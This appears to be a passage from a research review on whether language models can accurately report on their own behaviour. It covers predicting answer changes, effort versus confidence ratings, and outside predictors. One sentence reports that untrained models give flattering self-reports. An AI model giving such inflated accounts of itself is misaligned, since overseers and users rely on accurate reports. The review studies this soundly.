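In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got clearer gains with edits designed to explain real behaviour. A program searches user conversations for something unexpected in a model's responses, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had parameters named "max" and "min", but "max" did not mark the largest possible result. After the program renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

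Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on about 37,000 and 40,000 predictions of this kind. Both improved substantially, including on conversations from a source not used in training. They also improved on a different test, in which a user adds an opinion about a moral dilemma and the model must predict whether its verdict would change without that opinion. The smaller model answered "yes" every time before training. Afterwards, it recognised 82% of the real changes and wrongly predicted a change in 9% of the other cases. The larger model answered "no" every time before training and recognised only 11% of the changes afterwards.

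Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation and the proposed edit, did about as well as the trained models at separating edits that mattered from those that didn't. Its AUROC was within 0.03 of theirs on every set of real behaviours. Tools that describe a model's internal activations did not help Opus. Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the test from *Looking Inward* with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model on almost 24,000 examples about either itself or the other model, and each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Another team had found privileged access in the same two models, using a narrower set of hints, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ.

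### Asking about effort instead of confidence

All this training assumes that the untrained model reports poorly, but researchers may also have been asking the wrong question. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then give several ratings from 1 to 10, including their confidence, how much effort the question took, how able they were to answer it, and how pleasant it was. The researchers then checked which rating best separated right answers from wrong ones.

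Effort and ability ratings usually did better than confidence. Using each model's best rating instead of confidence raised the AUROC by an average of 10.1 percentage points for commercial models and 8.4 for open ones on the standard tasks, and by 6.7 and 8.9 on the hard ones. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the best of seven ratings, chosen after seeing the results, can never do worse than confidence. A better prompt for confidence can close the gap. When a small GPT-5.2 model listed its four best guesses before rating its confidence, the confidence rating had an AUROC of 0.89, the same as its ability rating. For the open models in that comparison, effort still did much better than confidence.

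Effort ratings worked best on reasoning tasks, while ratings of confidence and ability were more useful on factual recall. Effort is probably less useful for recall because a model can recall a wrong date as easily as a right one. Effort ratings were also less optimistic than confidence ratings.

These ratings came after the answer, when they are too late to help a user choose a model. In a second experiment, the models considered one or more of the ratings before deciding whether to answer a hard question. The table gives accuracy on the questions they answered:

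| What the model considered first | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it had to answer | 28.2% | 38.2% | 52.4% |
| Nothing, but it could decline | 32.2% | 44.4% | 52.5% |
| Confidence | 35.2% | 45.7% | 52.8% |
| Effort | 39.4% | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Confidence, effort and ability | 41.5% | 53.4% | 53.2% |

Claude and DeepSeek benefited, but Gemini's accuracy hardly changed. Gemini's ratings helped predict which questions it would get wrong, yet it seldom declined to answer them. A developer could get more from such a model by using a threshold on its ratings to choose which questions it answers than by letting the model choose.

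The same effort ratings might also help show which conditions degrade a model's performance. If the average rating rose from 3 on clear photographs to 7 on dark ones while stated confidence stayed at 90%, the effort ratings would reveal a problem that wasn't visible in the confidence scores. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared different tasks and did not test degraded inputs, so a model's effort ratings might stay as constant as its confidence when the inputs get worse.

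### Does the source of the knowledge matter?

On one view, privileged access doesn't matter to users. An accurate fog warning is equally useful to a driver whether it is based on the car's internal state or on a table of test results. Zeng and colleagues define success this way, which suits condition reports because anyone can check them against measured accuracy.

The opposing view is that a self-report without privileged access offers nothing an outside predictor couldn't, and that the outside predictor is often the better choice. It can take fewer resources, because one predictor can serve many models. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a single predictor on many models' records of right and wrong answers. That predictor outperformed both models trained to predict their own correctness and the stated confidence of much larger models. An outside predictor may also be safer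 to trust, because developers can test it separately and changing the main model doesn't silently change the predictor. Untrained self-reports also tend to be flattering, as the generic control showed.

The best argument for privileged access is that a model may be able to take account of changes in its own behaviour, while an outside predictor trained on older records would still be predicting the old behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, GPT-4o partly adjusted its predictions after such a change, although no one had described the new behaviour to it. It was still wrong almost two-thirds of the time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some further evidence that models have useful knowledge of themselves. It found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones.

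The case for an outside predictor is stronger for condition reports. A report on fog describes an average over many scenes, which developers can usually measure and give to any predictor. Blandfort and Pawar consider other models' measured behaviour a more demanding comparison than a second model trained on a limited set of examples, and self-reports have rarely beaten predictions based on that behaviour. Privileged access would be most valuable in conditions that nobody has measured, but users have no way to check the report in those conditions.

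### Training data for condition reports

None of these experiments trained a model to report how much a condition lowers its accuracy. Predicting which answers will change doesn't measure this, because some changes correct wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and blur changes 20 of its answers. If 15 go from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, accuracy falls to 70%. If 10 go each way, it stays at 80%. The meaningless words placed before GPT-5.5's questions likewise changed answers without lowering accuracy.

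The training labels would therefore have to be measured accuracy in each condition. These take more work than labels for changed answers, which need only two runs of the model, because they also require correct answers. Artificial damage makes this easier because the correct answer stays the same, as when a program darkens a photograph of a sheep. With 400 questions per condition, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points, and 20 conditions would require 8,000 scored answers. Some conditions should be left out of training to test whether a model trained on rain and snow can make useful predictions about fog.

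Developers would also have to repeat the measurements when the model changes, because a new version, further training or a more compressed format can alter how much a condition matters. Small changes may not require new measurements. Zeng and colleagues tried updating the labels during training and found no benefit, and in one test the results got worse. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) suggests that training can still work when some labels are out of date. Qwen3-8B's reports followed its current behaviour when at least 70% of the training labels matched that behaviour, but became unreliable at 60% or below.

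Training a model to report on itself can change its behaviour, as happened when Llama was trained on its own record. Karvonen and colleagues limited this by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's responses on ordinary conversations. The model's behaviour in those conversations stayed almost the same, and its predictions were no worse. A developer could therefore finish the model's other training, measure its accuracy in each condition, and then train it to report the results.
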